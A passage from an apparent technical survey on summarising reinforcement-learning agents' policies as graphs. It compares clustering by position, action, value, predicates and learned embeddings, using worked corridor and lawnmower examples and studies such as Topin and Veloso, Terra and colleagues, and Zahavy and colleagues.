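With three groups, the best sizes are three, three and two, at a cost of 2 + 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. The next best, four, two and two, cost 6. The sizes can come in any order, and in every order one group contains both −5 and −4:

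- {−8, −7, −6}, {−5, −4, −3}, {−2, −1}: the middle group has one "right" and two "lefts", so it predicts "left" and is wrong at −5. The agent appears to turn back just before the ball.
- {−8, −7}, {−6, −5, −4}, {−3, −2, −1}: the middle group predicts "right" and is wrong at −4, where the agent would walk into the end wall.
- {−8, −7, −6}, {−5, −4}, {−3, −2, −1}: the middle group is evenly split, so one of its two predictions is wrong.

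Fidelity is 7/8 each time, but the software's tie-breaking rule determines which mistake a reader sees. With four groups, the best split is into pairs, with a total within-group squared error of 4 × 0.5 = 2, against 3 for the next best. Splitting into pairs restores the boundary between −5 and −4, so fidelity returns to 8/8. The chain's forecasts also improve. The chain moves from each pair to the next half the time, so the probability of exactly four steps right is 3 × (1/2)⁴ = 3/16, or about 19%.

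More groups can lower fidelity because K-means starts afresh for each number of groups. The three-group solution removes the useful boundary from the two-group solution and draws two others, rather than subdividing the existing groups. If every new group lay inside an old one, fidelity on the same recording could not fall, because each new group could keep the old group's predicted action or switch to one that is more common within the new group.

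Hierarchical clustering guarantees such nesting by merging only whole groups. Arutyunova and Röglin (2022), in *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering*, point out that the best clusterings for different numbers of groups generally do not form a hierarchy, so nesting generally means accepting a worse clustering at some level. For the corridor, splitting one half of the two-group solution gives groups of four, two and two. This keeps 8/8 fidelity, but the squared error is 6 instead of 4.5, a third more. The increase is larger in the worst cases. When the aim is to minimise the largest radius of any group, Arutyunova and Röglin proved that some data sets force a nested family to have a largest radius four times the optimum at some level. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, showed that the worst-case factor is at least 1.618 when the aim is to minimise the sum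 of unsquared distances.

Choosing the number of groups automatically may not avoid the bad case. Grønlund and colleagues describe a variant of K-means that adds a fixed penalty for each group. With a penalty of 4, the totals for one to five groups are 46, 18, 16.5, 18 and 21.5, so the method selects three groups, the least faithful of the value summaries above. It minimises the spread of values without using the agent's actions.

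The two-group result also depends on where the centres start. If they start at −8 and −7, and a value halfway between centres goes to the higher one, the lower group grows from {−8} to {−8, −7} and then to {−8, −7, −6}, with the remaining values in the other group. The centres are then −7 and −3. Since −5 is halfway between them, it stays with the higher centre, and the algorithm stops at a cost of 12 and a fidelity of 7/8.

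### Merging by predicate

The predicate "carrying the ball" is false for the first four decisions and true for the last four. It produces the same two groups as merging by action, with 8/8 fidelity and the same misleading chain. Unlike the action measure, it lets someone place a new state in a group without consulting the agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe surrogate agents, which act from a policy graph in place of the original. A surrogate that used this graph as a rule in the real corridor, checking the predicate at every step, would go right until it had the ball and then go left. This would reproduce the run exactly, even though the graph fails as a Markov chain.

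The label "carrying" also suggests that picking up the ball causes the turn, which the recording does not establish. An agent that ignored the ball and counted four steps before turning would leave the same record. If someone moved the ball to cell 2, an agent that turns on picking it up would turn there, while the step counter would continue to cell 4. The action and two-group value summaries contain the same groups as the "carrying" summary, but they do not suggest that the ball triggers the turn.

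"Near the ball", defined as being in cell 3 or 4, is just as easy to understand. It is true for one "right" decision and two "left" decisions, so its node predicts "left" and is correct twice. The other node has three "right" decisions and two "left" decisions, so it predicts "right" and is correct three times. Fidelity is (2 + 3)/8 = 5/8, no better than for the five position nodes.

Three of the five decisions made away from the ball lead to another state away from it, one leads to a state near it, and one ends the run. A run that leaves the "away" node is therefore equally likely to approach the ball or to end. A reader would conclude that half of all runs never come near the ball.

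### Merging only identical futures

Topin and Veloso describe an ideal in which states share a group only if the agent's distribution of actions is the same at every later step. They approximate this with value, which is easier to compute. The ideal puts each of the corridor's eight states in its own group, because no two have the same number of steps left before the turn or the end.

Partition refinement starts with two groups, "right" and "left", and splits off one decision at a time, working backwards from the end of the run. After six splits there are eight groups. The result satisfies the lumpability condition, and every arrow has probability 1, but it is only the recording drawn as a graph.

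The table leaves out the end node when counting nodes.

| Similarity measure | Nodes | Action fidelity | What a reader would wrongly conclude |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Position | 5 | 5/8 | The agent wavers in the middle cells and reaches the ball in one run out of four |
| Action | 2 | 8/8 | The length of each leg varies, with exactly four steps right in 11% of runs |
| Value, two groups | 2 | 8/8 | The same as for action |
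| Value, three groups | 3 | 7/8 | The agent turns a step early, walks on into the wall, or chooses at random around the ball |
| Value, four groups | 4 | 8/8 | The length of each leg varies, with exactly four steps right in 19% of runs |
| "Carrying the ball" | 2 | 8/8 | The same as for action, and perhaps that the ball must be what triggers the turn |
| "Near the ball" | 2 | 5/8 | Half of all runs never come near the ball |
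| Identical futures | 8 | 8/8 | Nothing about the recorded run, but the graph summarises nothing |

### Finer groups and value error

Nested refinement protects action fidelity but not every other measure of faithfulness. In *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues measured the average gap between each state's true value and the value calculated from its group. They proved that splitting a group can increase this gap, even in an environment with no randomness and only one available action.

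The corridor has the same property. If all eight states are merged into one node, one decision in eight ends the run, so the chain's expected number of remaining steps is eight from every state. The true number falls from 8 to 1 along the corridor, so the errors rise from 0 to 7, with an average of 28/8 = 3.5.

Splitting that node by position gives the expected steps found earlier, which are 8, 7, 12, 15 and 16 for cells 0 to 4. The value errors for the eight decisions, in order, are now 0, 0, 6, 10, 12, 12, 10 and 6, which average 56/8 = 7. The split raises action fidelity from 4/8 to 5/8 but doubles the average value error. Five nodes are therefore better than one for guessing the agent's next move, but worse for estimating how many steps it still needs.

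### How far a constructed case reaches

The corridor is a counterexample to the claims that more groups always give higher action fidelity and that perfect action fidelity guarantees correct forecasts. It does not show how often either claim fails for trained agents, or how the similarity measures rank in general.

Small changes to the corridor alter the results. If the agent stops at cell 2 on the way back, it makes four "right" decisions and two "left" decisions, with values from −6 to −1. K-means with two groups splits them three and three, which puts the last "right" with the two "lefts" and lowers fidelity to 5/6. Grouping by value predicted every action in the original corridor because the two legs were equally long. Grouping by position did badly because the legs overlapped, and it would predict every action on a circular route with no repeated cells.

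Drawing finer distinctions between situations can lead a poker program to a weaker strategy, though this failure may not be common. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested whether finer distinctions produce stronger strategies in a six-card game small enough to solve exactly. It measured how much a perfectly informed opponent could win from the computed strategy. When both players had the same merged view of the cards, the first player could lose up to 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When that player had the full view and the opponent in the model kept the merged one, the figure rose to 349. However, the paper also reports that, roughly speaking, the program that solved the largest abstract game had won the annual computer poker competition each year.

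## Experiments that merge states by predicates and named features

In the corridor, "carrying the ball" predicted every action and "near the ball" only five in eight, though both are equally easy to understand. Anyone who summarises a trained agent with predicates risks choosing one that is easy to understand but predicts the agent's actions poorly. They usually have many more features to choose from and don't yet know which ones the agent responds to.

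### The shortest description of an action

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers people's questions about a robot's policy. The system describes each recorded state by which operator-written predicates are true of it, and merges states that have the same description. To explain when the robot takes an action, the system collects the descriptions of all states in which the robot was recorded taking that action. It then looks for the shortest combination of predicates, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covers all of these descriptions, using the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which simplifies logical formulas.

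Suppose a lawnmower has a rain sensor, and three predicates describe its state: the battery is low, the mower is near the dock, and the grass is wet. Three digits give the values of these predicates in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The mower heads for the dock when the digits are 001, 011, 100, 101 or 111.

1. Join any two descriptions that differ in a single digit, and put a dash in its place. This gives 0-1, -01, -11, 1-1 and 10-.
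2. Do the same with the results. 0-1 and 1-1 join into --1, and so do -01 and -11. Nothing joins with 10-.
3. Keep the fewest patterns that cover all five descriptions. Only --1 covers 001 and only 10- covers 100, so both are necessary.

The mower heads for the dock when the grass is wet, or when the battery is low and the dock is not near.

The algorithm ignores how often anything happened. Suppose someone once pressed the recall button while the mower was far from the dock on dry grass with a charged battery, which adds 000 to the list. The algorithm then merges 000, 001, 100 and 101 into -0-, and the answer becomes "when the grass is wet or the dock is not near". This single odd step makes the answer shorter but wrong for most of an ordinary afternoon's mowing. If someone also presses the button once under each of the two remaining descriptions, the list contains all eight, and the formula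 is true in every state.

This problem occurs in practice. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the method on agents for two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The method gave no explanation for either agent because every possible description occurred with at least one of the actions. The algorithm is also slow with long lists of predicates, since each extra predicate roughly triples the computation in the worst case.

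Hayes and Shah applied their system to three kinds of controllers: conditional logic, reinforcement learning with a table of values, and deep reinforcement learning. The system answered general and targeted questions, and they report that it helped non-experts diagnose faults. Topin and Veloso point out that the explanations depend on a model learned from demonstrations and on variables the operator marked as important.

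### From one robot to a team

*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) summarises a team's behaviour with predicates that each record whether a particular agent has completed a particular task. Three robots with four tasks need twelve predicates, so there are at most 4,096 abstract states, however large the map. The method treats a positive reward as a sign that the agent has completed a task, so unrewarded behaviour cannot change the abstract state. If a robot blocks a corridor for a minute before putting out a fire, the graph records only that it put out the fire.

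That method assumes a single joint policy for the whole team. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) deals with agents that each follow their own policy and observe only their surroundings. The paper replaces the policy graph with a *Hasse diagram*, whose nodes are completed tasks, labelled with the agents that did them. An arrow from one task to another means that the first came before the second. Suppose robot 1 clears rubble, robot 2 puts out a fire, and the two then rescue a victim together, while robot 3 checks the stairs. Arrows lead from the rubble and the fire to the rescue. No arrow connects the stairs to the rescue, because the robots' individual task sequences don't show which came first.

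The Quine-McCluskey algorithm then extracts conditions from many such diagrams, and a template turns them into sentences. In these sentences, tasks with a known order "must" happen before the rescue, and tasks with no known order "may" need to. An answer in the style of Hayes and Shah has only "must" conditions, so it can present a coincidental order as a requirement.

Boggess and colleagues compared their diagrams with a separate policy graph for each agent, adapted from CAPS, a method for single agents. With nine agents and seven tasks in a search-and-rescue simulation, a diagram had 8 nodes, while the policy graphs had 534 in total. But each diagram covers only one run, while the policy graphs cover a hundred. All hundred runs produced different diagrams, so drawing them all would take 800 nodes. The diagrams have much in common, with only six different arrow counts among them. But Boggess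 and colleagues' interface shows only the three most frequent plans, which here would cover three of the hundred runs.

There can also be too many "may" conditions for most people to plan around. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and nineteen tasks, the explanations of when a task happens contained 153 "may" conditions and no "must" conditions. These explanations are still more accurate about the order of events than the baseline's, which contained 267 conditions and presented all of them as certain.

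### Splitting by action, then by value

Topin and Veloso's top-down splitting chooses among features automatically, though a person must still supply the candidates. After dividing the states by action, it keeps splitting on the feature with the highest score until no score exceeds a threshold, ε. In symbols, the score of feature f in group c is

$$I_f(c) = \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(q_f)} = |q_1 - q_0|\sqrt{p_0\,p_1}$$

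where q₁ and q₀ are the average values with and without the feature, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of such states. The score is the standard deviation of a quantity that equals q₁ with probability p₁ and q₀ with probability p₀. A group can be split on each feature only once, so the running time grows at most with the square of the number of features, and in proportion to the number of recorded steps.

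Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm in PrereqWorld, which they designed to resemble a production line. The agent must make a particular item, which may need other items as ingredients, and those may need ingredients of their own. Each state lists the items the agent has. Making an item usually uses up its ingredients, and the agent loses one point for every step except the last.

One of their examples has four items. Item 1, the goal, needs items 3 and 4, and item 3 needs item 4. Item 2 isn't needed. An agent that starts with nothing should therefore make 4, 3, 4 and 1, in that order.

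| In hand, apart from item 2 | Action | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Items 3 and 4 | Make 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 only | Make 4 | −1 |
| Item 4 only | Make 3 | −2 |
| Neither | Make 4 | −3 |

Each row stands for two states, one with item 2 and one without. Dividing the states by action gives three groups, and only the "make 4" group contains states with different values. The average value in that group is −1 with item 3 and −3 without it. If the recordings contain each state equally often, item 3 scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and item 2 correctly scores zero.

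Topin and Veloso set ε to the smallest difference in value between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 in PrereqWorld. A score of 1 does not exceed this threshold, so the algorithm stops with three nodes. From "make 4", the graph leads to "make 1" and "make 3" half the time each, although the agent's next action depends entirely on whether it has item 3. A threshold just below 1 would split the node and make every transition certain.

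The problem goes beyond this tie. Topin and Veloso say that once the algorithm stops, changing a feature should not be expected to change the value by more than ε. But √(p₀p₁) is never more than a half, so average values can differ by 2ε without causing a split. Rare features allow a larger difference. If one state in a hundred has the feature, √(p₀p₁) is about 0.1, and the difference can reach about 10ε. With a threshold that seems strict, the algorithm may therefore merge rare but critical states with ordinary ones.

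### Equal values, different futures

Topin and Veloso use value as a substitute for the agent's future actions, partly because most trained agents already have a value estimate. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, so the agent probably treats them alike.

For example, suppose a delivery robot drives down a hall to a junction, then turns left if it is carrying a letter or right if it is carrying a parcel. Both destinations are equally far away and earn the same reward. The robot's action is "forward" in every hall state, and the value at each point in the hall is the same for both loads. If letters and parcels are equally common, the feature "carrying a parcel" scores exactly zero, and the algorithm will not split on it at any threshold, however low. The graph then shows the robot going forward and turning left or right at random.

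Topin and Veloso also use the chosen features to explain individual decisions. They say that the agent is "oblivious" to changes in the features that the algorithm did not use for a state's group. A reader would conclude that this robot's load does not matter in the hall, even though the load determines where the robot is going.

The algorithm can miss even large differences in value because it scores one feature at a time. Suppose a machine works when its two switches are both on or both off, and jams otherwise. The value is 0 when it works and −10 when it jams. If the four settings are equally common, the average value is −5 whether a given switch is on or off. Both switches therefore score zero, and the algorithm leaves working and jammed machines in the same node. Topin and Veloso suspect that taking one split at a time, in a fixed greedy order, caused the errors in their tests.

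### What the PrereqWorld tests measured

The first test measured how well the algorithm identified which features matter in a given state, using fifteen items, which give 32,768 states. Topin and Veloso generated 100 versions of the environment for each data point and checked 1,000 states in each. With recordings of 10% of the unfinished states, the algorithm correctly classified over 93% of features as important or unimportant. With 80% of the states, it classified 98.7% correctly. These figures combine both classifications, so they would also be high if most features were unimportant and the algorithm labelled them that way.

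In the second test, they predicted the agent's action several steps ahead by following the graph's arrows. The predictions were consistently correct when making an item had a deterministic outcome, so merges like the one in the four-item example cannot have been common. When chance determined whether the agent lost its ingredients, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased. Topin and Veloso attribute the decline to averaging transition probabilities over the states in a node.

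The third test increased the number of items from 5 to 30, which raised the number of states from 32 to 1,073,741,824. The number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. The reduction is impressive, but the environment makes it easier. Each added item doubles the number of states, while Topin and Veloso kept the expected length of a solution to about twice the number of items. Many of the extra states differ only in items that don't affect what the agent does next. The recordings weren't reduced in the same way, since they covered half of all unfinished states in every case.

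PrereqWorld suits the method in two other ways. Its features are already yes-or-no statements that a person can read, and together they describe the state completely. An algorithm called value iteration, rather than a neural network, calculated the policies and values from the environment's known rules. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works when value estimates are wrong, as they were for the Seaquest agent with a diver aboard.

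### Merging by contrast

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, grouped states to compare several agents, or one agent at several stages of training. They looked for the groups that made the differences clearest.

Let J_i be the distribution of agent i's recorded moves between groups, so that J_i(x, x′) is the share of all its moves that go from x to x′. Let ρ_i be the weight given to that agent. The method looks for m groups that maximise

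$$H\Big(\sum_i \rho_i J_i\Big) - \sum_i \rho_i H(J_i) - \alpha(m-1)$$

where H is entropy. The first two terms make up the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much a single move between groups reveals about which agent made it. The last term charges α for every extra group.

Suppose one mower always works on the left half of a lawn and another always works on the right, and both move up and down in the same way. With the whole lawn as one group, every move looks the same and the divergence is zero. Dividing the lawn into left and right always shows which mower is working, so the divergence rises to one bit. Dividing it into top and bottom doesn't help tell the mowers apart, so the divergence stays at zero. With α = 0.05, the first division raises the total by 0.95, and the second lowers it by 0.05.

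The algorithm starts with a single group and repeatedly makes the cut that most increases the total. Each cut is a threshold on one coordinate, such as y = 3, so every group is a box that a few inequalities can describe. A similar procedure then divides the training period into time windows.

Bewley and colleagues first tried this on an agent that learned to cross a maze over 750 episodes. The method produced 12 groups and 10 time windows. It had no information about the walls, but its first and third cuts fell exactly on them, because the agent's ability to get past the walls changed so much during training. The graphs for successive windows also showed a temporary fault in the sixth window, when the agent often got stuck below the upper wall.

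Their second agent, which had to land a spacecraft, acted at random for 250 episodes and then learned for another 250. As expected, all the boundaries between time windows fell in the learning phase. Eight of the eleven cuts between groups concerned horizontal position or speed. Bewley and colleagues explain that gravity largely controls the vertical motion, which therefore stayed much the same throughout training.

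The small number of vertical cuts shows how contrast changes the summary, since height matters to a landing spacecraft. The method omits whatever all the agents have in common, however important it is. If two mowers flatten the flowerbed equally often, their graphs may not give the flowerbed its own node. With only one agent and one stage, the divergence is zero for any set of groups, so the algorithm never makes a cut. The method is useful for finding out what an update has changed, but not whether either version is safe.

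A cut may also appear without a change in the agent's choices. J_i includes how often an agent visits each group, so two agents that act identically in every state but start in different places will produce a contrast. Conversely, agents that reach the same next state by different actions look the same, because the recordings contain states but no actions. Bewley and colleagues suggest adding actions to the state as an extension.

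### Clusters of predicate descriptions

Terra and colleagues developed their method to overcome the problems they had found in Hayes and Shah's. A person asks a question such as "When will you do this action?", and a language model translates it into a database query. They used a fixed template to write the explanation because the three language models they tried for that job left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

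Each predicate can have several levels, such as low, medium and high. The method turns each retrieved state into a list of levels and groups the lists with K-means. In each cluster, it ranks the distinct lists by frequency and keeps the most common ones until they cover a chosen share of the steps, called the *inclusion threshold*, θ. It then reports only the predicates that have the same level in every list it keeps. The template joins these predicates with "and" and the clusters with "or".

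The choice of θ can change an explanation completely. Suppose one cluster contains 100 steps in which the mower headed for the dock:

| Steps | Battery | Dock | Grass |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 60 | Low | Not near | Dry |
| 25 | Low | Not near | Wet |
| 10 | Charged | Not near | Wet |
| 5 | Charged | Near | Wet |

With θ = 0.7, the method keeps the first two descriptions, which cover 85 steps. They differ on the grass, so the explanation includes only what they share: "the battery is low and the dock is not near". It omits rain, the only reason for the other 15 trips. With θ = 1, the method keeps all four descriptions, which have no predicate in common, so the explanation is empty.

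Terra and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into rules and comparing the rules' predictions with 10,000 recorded steps from each agent. If a condition appeared under several actions, the rules favoured the action most common under that condition. If a state met no condition, the rules used the nearest condition. Raising θ from 0.7 to 1 lowered average accuracy across the test environments from 67.4% to 63.1%, and lowered the F1 score, which gives more weight to rare actions, from 54.4 to 42.6.

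Terra and colleagues conclude that infrequent descriptions are most likely outliers. The mower example suggests that including every description can lower the score even when the unusual behaviour is real and consistent, because one unusual description is enough to remove a predicate from the report. Their result supports leaving rare cases out of this kind of summary, but it is weak evidence that they are noise.

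The new method did not clearly predict actions better than the old one. For an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft, the new method needed an average of 24 conditions, compared with 57 for the old one, but it left 17% of states uncovered and was 41.4% accurate, compared with 42.8%. For an agent that adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 72.6% and 72.0%, and the old one had the better F1 score. The new method's advantage is that it always gives some answer, including for the two agents that the old one could not explain.

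How the predicates were divided into levels mattered more. When Terra and colleagues increased the number of levels from two to five, average accuracy rose from 74.7% to 80.2%, and the number of conditions rose from about 15 to 20. With seven levels, accuracy fell to 79.4% and more states were left uncovered. For the spacecraft, boundaries chosen to separate the agent's actions gave 49.0% accuracy, compared with 33.8% for boundaries at the median.

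But boundaries that suit the agent may confuse the reader. In an example from Terra and colleagues, an expert calls a signal-quality measure high above 13 decibels, while the recordings divide more cleanly at 10. With the boundary at 10, "high" in the explanation includes values between 10 and 13 decibels, which the expert would not call high.

Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the environments in place of the original agents. The pole-balancing rules predicted 73% of the agent's actions but earned only about 17% of the top score, because a few mistakes in critical states can end a run. With the antennas, more accurate rules earned less. Rules with two levels predicted 70.4% of the agent's actions and earned 10.88 points, close to the original agent's 11.08, while the most accurate rules, with six levels, predicted 80.2% but earned 10.10. A summary that predicts an agent's actions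 well therefore may not be a safe replacement for it, and a high reward doesn't show that the summary describes the agent well.

### Behaviour that no predicate names

All these methods depend on a list of features that someone has chosen or recorded. If two states agree on every feature in the list, no algorithm, threshold or amount of data can separate them. This limits action fidelity. If d stands for a description and a for an action, then for any summary that uses only these descriptions,

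$$\text{action fidelity} \le \sum_d \Pr(d)\,\max_a \Pr(a \mid d)$$

because the best possible prediction for each description is its most common action.

The limit can be very high even when the summary leaves out something important. Suppose the mower always stops for hedgehogs, which it meets once in every 200 steps, and nobody has written a predicate about hedgehogs. If its other actions are predictable, a summary can still reach 99.5% fidelity. A policy graph would show the mower stopping very rarely and at random on dry grass with a charged battery. Terra and colleagues' rules would never predict a stop, because driving forward is far more common under the same description.

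If an agent always takes the same action in the same state, but the recordings show different actions under one description, the list of predicates must lack something that the agent responds to. Terra and colleagues count the conditions that appear under more than one action, and this number fell from 2.9 with two levels to 0.3 with seven. They treat these duplicates as conflicting information to reduce, but duplicates can also help identify a missing predicate.

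In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use predicates defined by a user to learn logical rules for when an agent takes each action. They then measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour for each action separately, so a good average doesn't hide a poor match on a rare action. They use this measure to identify the actions about which the agent is more confident. However, an action may score low because the agent is responding consistently to something outside the user's list of predicates, rather than because it is less confident.

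Some differences in behaviour don't appear in a policy graph. Two mowers might turn left equally often in every merged state, one to avoid hedgehogs and the other to chase them, and their graphs could be identical. More recordings of the same features would not reveal the difference, but someone watching a video of the lawn would notice it at once.

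## Experiments that cluster learned representations

A summary built from predicates cannot separate situations that nobody thought to distinguish, but the agent's network may already separate them. The network turns each observation into an embedding before choosing an action, so anything in the observation that affects the choice must also affect the embedding. Clustering the embeddings can therefore reveal these distinctions. However, nobody knows beforehand what the distance between two embeddings means, and the clusters have no labels.

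### From activations to clusters

In 2016, Zahavy and colleagues applied this idea to deep Q-networks, which take in frames from an Atari game and estimate the action value of every possible move. They trained networks on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded 120,000 states from each game. For every state, they saved the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer, just before the action values. They prepared these numbers in three steps:

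1. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaced the 512 numbers with the 50 weighted combinations that vary most.
2. An algorithm called t-SNE turned the 50 numbers into two, which give the state's position on a flat map.
3. The network's value estimate became a third coordinate, and the researchers rescaled all three coordinates to have the same variance.

Value therefore makes up a third of the variance that the clustering algorithm works with.

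*t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) places each point near the points that were its neighbours in the original data, at the expense of larger distances. It first calculates how strongly each point x_i counts another point x_j as a neighbour:

$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width σ_i is smaller in crowded regions, so every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets that number, the *perplexity*. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, a companion paper on the same three games, set it to 30. The algorithm averages the two directions, p_{j|i} and p_{i|j}, and divides by the number of points to get p_ij. For positions y on the map, closeness is

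$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm then gradually moves the points on the map to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. With 30 neighbours out of 120,000 states, the layout depends on very small neighbourhoods. Many of a frame's nearest neighbours are probably the frames just before and after it, so states that are close on the map may simply be close in time.

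Ordinary K-means would assign each state on this map to the nearest centre. Zahavy and colleagues instead compared each centre μ_i with a window of 2w + 1 consecutive states:

$$c(x_t) = \arg\min_i \sum_{j=t-w}^{t+w} \lVert x_j - \mu_i\rVert^2$$

Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and three consecutive states lie at 2, 6 and 2. On its own, the middle state is closer to 10. With w = 1, the squared distances from 0 add up to 4 + 36 + 4 = 44 and those from 10 add up to 64 + 16 + 64 = 144, so the middle state joins the group at 0. Multiplying out the squares shows that the rule always chooses the centre nearest to the average of the window. It therefore has much the same effect as the sliding average in Behavior Graphs.

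The window can hide a brief event by assigning it to the same cluster as whatever surrounds it. Baram and colleagues found that a short window gives compact clusters with complicated transitions, while a long window gives looser clusters that the agent leaves less often. Zahavy and colleagues also ignored very short visits to a cluster and removed arrows with a probability below 0.1. If the agent fails after one in twenty visits to a node, the finished graph has no arrow for that failure.

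### Choosing among clusterings

Zahavy and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 15 to 25 and w from 1 to 7, which gives 77 combinations, and ranked the resulting models by four criteria. In the table, v is the network's value estimate, v_G is the value calculated from the graph, n_i is the number of states in cluster i, and P_ij is the probability of moving from cluster i to cluster j.

| Criterion | Calculation | Meaning of a low score |
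|---|---|---|
| Value error | $\lVert v - v_G\rVert / \lVert v\rVert$ | The graph and the network agree about future reward |
| Inertia | Sum of squared distances from each state to its centre | The states in a cluster are close together |
| Intensity factor | Moves that leave a cluster, divided by moves within it | The agent stays in a cluster for a long time |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i n_i \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$ | Each cluster has few likely exits |

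v_G is the solution of v = r + γᵏPv, where r is the reward collected along an arrow and k is the number of steps it takes. This gives v_G = (I − γᵏP)⁻¹r, though Zahavy and colleagues print a plus sign instead of the minus, presumably by mistake. They did not know the true values, so they compared v_G with the network's own estimates, averaged over each cluster. A graph can therefore score well by reproducing the network's errors.

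They selected the model whose worst rank across the four criteria was best. A model that came fifth, third, eighth and second would beat one that came first on three criteria and ninth on the other. None of the criteria uses the agent's actions, so the selected model may not have high action fidelity. For the same reason, a clustering chosen for its compact values in the corridor example had the lowest fidelity among the value summaries.

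As a check, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters. Zahavy and colleagues report that none of them beat the chosen model "for all the evaluation criteria", so some may have beaten it on three of the four. Baram and colleagues write "for any of the evaluation criteria", which is a much stronger result. Under either wording, random clusters are easy to beat, because an agent whose states are assigned at random to 20 equal groups changes group on 95% of its steps. Cutting each recording into a few long stretches of time would greatly reduce both the intensity factor and the entropy without explaining anything about the policy.

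A more demanding test used new runs. Baram and colleagues built a graph from 100 runs, then calculated one set of transition probabilities from the highest-scoring runs and another from the lowest-scoring ones. During 60 further runs, they stopped the agent once its path through the graph fitted the low-scoring set better. They report that the remaining Breakout runs averaged 400 points, compared with 293 for all runs. The averages were 6,780 and 5,641 in Seaquest, and 241 and 230 in Pacman. The rule only screened out poor runs and did not improve the agent's play, but moves between clusters evidently contained some information about how a run would end. A drop in the network's value estimate might have given the same warning, but neither paper reports that comparison.

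### A maze that needed a different distance

Before turning to Atari, Zahavy and colleagues drew their maze agent, which fetches a ball and returns, in four ways. A graph of every state and every single move was too large to follow. Colouring the moves by the skill in use made it clearer, but people rarely have a list of an agent's skills. Clustering the coordinates made the graph small but mixed the outward and return journeys, as position did in the corridor. The fourth graph used the mirrored coordinates. In the formula, b is 1 once the agent has reached the ball and L is the width of the maze:

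$$\phi(x,y) = \begin{cases}(x,\,y) & \text{if } b = 0\\ (2L - x,\,y) & \text{if } b = 1\end{cases}$$

In a maze ten cells wide, the cell (3, 4) is recorded as (3, 4) on the way out and as (17, 4) on the way back. This puts the two visits 14 cells apart, so K-means separates them. The arrows between clusters show the agent's overall route, and the moves within each cluster show how it carries out each part of that route.

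Adding b as a third coordinate would probably have had much less effect on the K-means clusters, because two visits to the same cell would differ by only 1 in squared distance, while two cells two steps apart in a straight line differ by 4. Even the mirrored map leaves some states close together. At x = 9, the two visits are at 9 and 11, so a cluster could still mix the journeys near the line where the two copies meet.

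The maze example shows that K-means can recover an agent's routes if the distance it uses already reflects what matters to the agent. The researchers knew that the ball mattered in the maze, so they designed the distance to reflect it. In the Atari experiments, they wanted to know whether the network had learned such a distance in training.

### Breakout and Seaquest

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy rows of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side and send the ball above the bricks, where it scores repeatedly and cannot be lost. Zahavy and colleagues first examined the map by hand, colouring it by features such as the ball's position and the number of missing bricks. In three clusters, which differed in the ball's position and direction, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until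 it finished the tunnel, then moved to other clusters, where the ball was above or below the bricks. The automatic method recovered most of this structure.

One cluster contained states in which a bug in the game software let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network assigned these states high values, as it did to states with a completed tunnel. A person writing predicates for Breakout would probably not include this bug. Colouring the map by time also exposed a weakness in the agent. When few bricks were left, it kept returning to the same states while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting a brick.

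The Seaquest map separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had collected a diver. The 512 activations therefore preserved a distinction that was absent from the network's value estimates. The clusters also showed that the agent could enter the refuelling sequence from two regions of the map, depending on its oxygen level when it picked up the diver, and that it always left through the same one. In one refuelling cluster, the agent surfaced before it had used up its oxygen.

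"Has a diver" correctly describes those clusters, but a reader could wrongly infer that the agent understood why divers are useful. Zahavy and colleagues also made images showing which pixels most affected the network's value estimate. In one, a diver stood out, but the agent was shooting at it as though it were an enemy. The agent also never collected more than two divers, although the large rewards require six.

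### What a t-SNE map preserves

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data, which is a good theoretical reason to look for clusters on these maps. However, it is difficult to infer the structure of the data from the map.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly and barely clustered data can produce exactly the same map. This happens because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction for p_{j|i} by the same number, which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 gives 101 and 104, so points in different clusters are only 1.5% farther apart than points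 in the same one, but t-SNE draws the same map.

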